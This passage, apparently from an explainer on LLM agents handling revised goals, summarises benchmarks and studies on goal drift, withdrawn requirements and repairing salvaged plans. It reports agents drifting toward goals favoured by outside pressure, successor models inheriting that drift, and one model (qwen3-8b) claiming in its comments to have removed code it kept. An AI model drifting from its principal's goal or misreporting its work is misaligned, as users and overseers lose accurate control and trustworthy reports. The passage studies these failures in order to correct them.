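An agent can also make the opposite error and abandon too much of the old goal. Suppose the user asked early on for a gluten-free lunch for one guest. If the agent treats the move to Porto as a new request, it may order 12 ordinary lunches. It may also accept a change from someone with no authority to make it, such as a guest who writes that the following week would be better.

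Arike and colleagues tested whether outside pressure could have this effect. The principal's goal stayed the same, but the agent received news stories and stakeholder emails that favoured the other goal without instructing it to switch. On a scale from 0 to 1, models told simply to maximise profit drifted by 0.51 to 0.93, and those told simply to reduce emissions drifted by 0.25 to 0.37. Drift fell considerably when the instructions told the agent to pursue only its stated goal and completely ignore the other one.

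In Menon and colleagues' tests, newer models showed almost no drift under the same kind of pressure. But when Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, they continued its drift. An agent that takes over half-finished work may therefore also adopt the mistaken goal behind it.

Telling an agent to stick to its original goal is a risky remedy, because the instruction could also make it resist a real change of goal. A safer remedy would be to have the agent check who sent a message and whether that person is allowed to change the goal. If a guest emails about the dates, the agent should ask the user before changing the plan, but it can change the plan directly when the message comes from the user.

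In an early trial, Zhu found that models almost never broke a requirement that was still in force, but followed withdrawn ones between 10% and 65% of the time. Those requirements were very easy to follow, though, and an agent may be more likely to forget a request for a gluten-free lunch mentioned once, forty steps earlier. It's therefore hard to say which error is more common.

### Three checks on salvaged work

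An agent can write out the whole request as it now stands, without referring to earlier versions, and work from that. For the Lisbon case, it might write, "Arrange a meeting in Porto for 12 people on the original dates, with a gluten-free lunch for one and the shortest reasonable journey." Rewriting the instructions this way gave the best score in DynaRev. In the IntentFlux tests with tools, restating the final request at the end of the conversation raised the average score after revisions from 0.594 to 0.720.

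Zhu compared a fresh statement with shorter reminders, using qwen3-8b:

| What the model receives | Withdrawn function still in the code |
|---|---|
| The conversation | 13.5% |
| The conversation and an irrelevant note | 14.0% |
| The conversation and a note about the withdrawal | 8.7% |
| The conversation and a note with a positive replacement | 4.7% |
| A fresh list of the current requirements | 0% |

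The checker could not read 6.0% of the programs that came with the fresh list, compared with 0.2% normally. Even if every unreadable program had contained the withdrawn function, the fresh list would still have done better.

Restating the goal can also introduce errors. If the user asked for "somewhere cheaper" than a particular hotel, a restatement that says "cheap" loses the comparison. For DynaRev, Zhang and colleagues required every such comparison to have a clear reference point, such as a named price. An agent should do the same and then show the restatement to the user, who can spot a missing requirement, such as lunch, more easily in a three-line restatement than in a long transcript.

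An agent that keeps work from an old plan has to connect each booking, document and remaining task to the new goal. Suppose it has booked flights and a room in Lisbon for a group, and the goal changes to getting the group to Porto with a short journey. The flights still have a purpose, because they get people to within three hours of Porto by train, but stating that purpose makes the conflict with a short journey obvious. "They get people to Lisbon" and "We've already paid for them" don't count as purposes, because neither relates to the new goal. The room in Lisbon no longer has a purpose.

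No experiment described here tests this check directly, but the nearest evidence comes from *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), which examines why agents repeat finished steps. In that study, a larger model treated a request as a new order and checked whether it could carry out the step, but not whether the step was still needed. An accurate checklist helped only partly. A note that named the finished step and told the model not to redo it worked best. An agent's record should therefore include whether each item is done as well as what it is for, such as "12 flights to Lisbon, already bought, do not buy again".

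A model may also give a plausible purpose for something useless, or report removing something it kept, as qwen3-8b did in its comments. The check is more reliable if the agent must cite a specific line of the restated goal, and if a person or another program compares its answers with the actual bookings.

The agent should compare its plan with one from a second planner, or a fresh run of the same model, that hasn't seen the old plan or the conversation. This planner receives the restated goal, the current bookings and the cost of changing them. If its plan is cheaper or better for the guests, the agent should either adopt it or be able to explain why not.

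Asking the original agent to question itself is less dependable. Xiao and Yu told models that had received a wrong guess to search for evidence against their leading answer. GLM-5 became 30 points more accurate, but MiniMax M2.5 became 10.5 points less accurate, even though it opened more of the opposing evidence. A fresh run avoids the old context, and IntentFlux suggests that this could help, because scores there were higher with the final request alone than with the true list and the conversation. On DynaRev, however, clearing the history hardly changed the score. Neither benchmark tested a comparison of two plans.

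In the Lisbon case, a fresh planner would probably have the guests fly directly to Porto, and comparing the two plans would reveal the extra six hours on the train. But the comparison can reveal this only if the restated goal mentions the journey. If the agent leaves the journey out and the Lisbon fares are non-refundable, both plans may keep the flights and add trains, and their agreement will seem to confirm that the repaired plan is sound.
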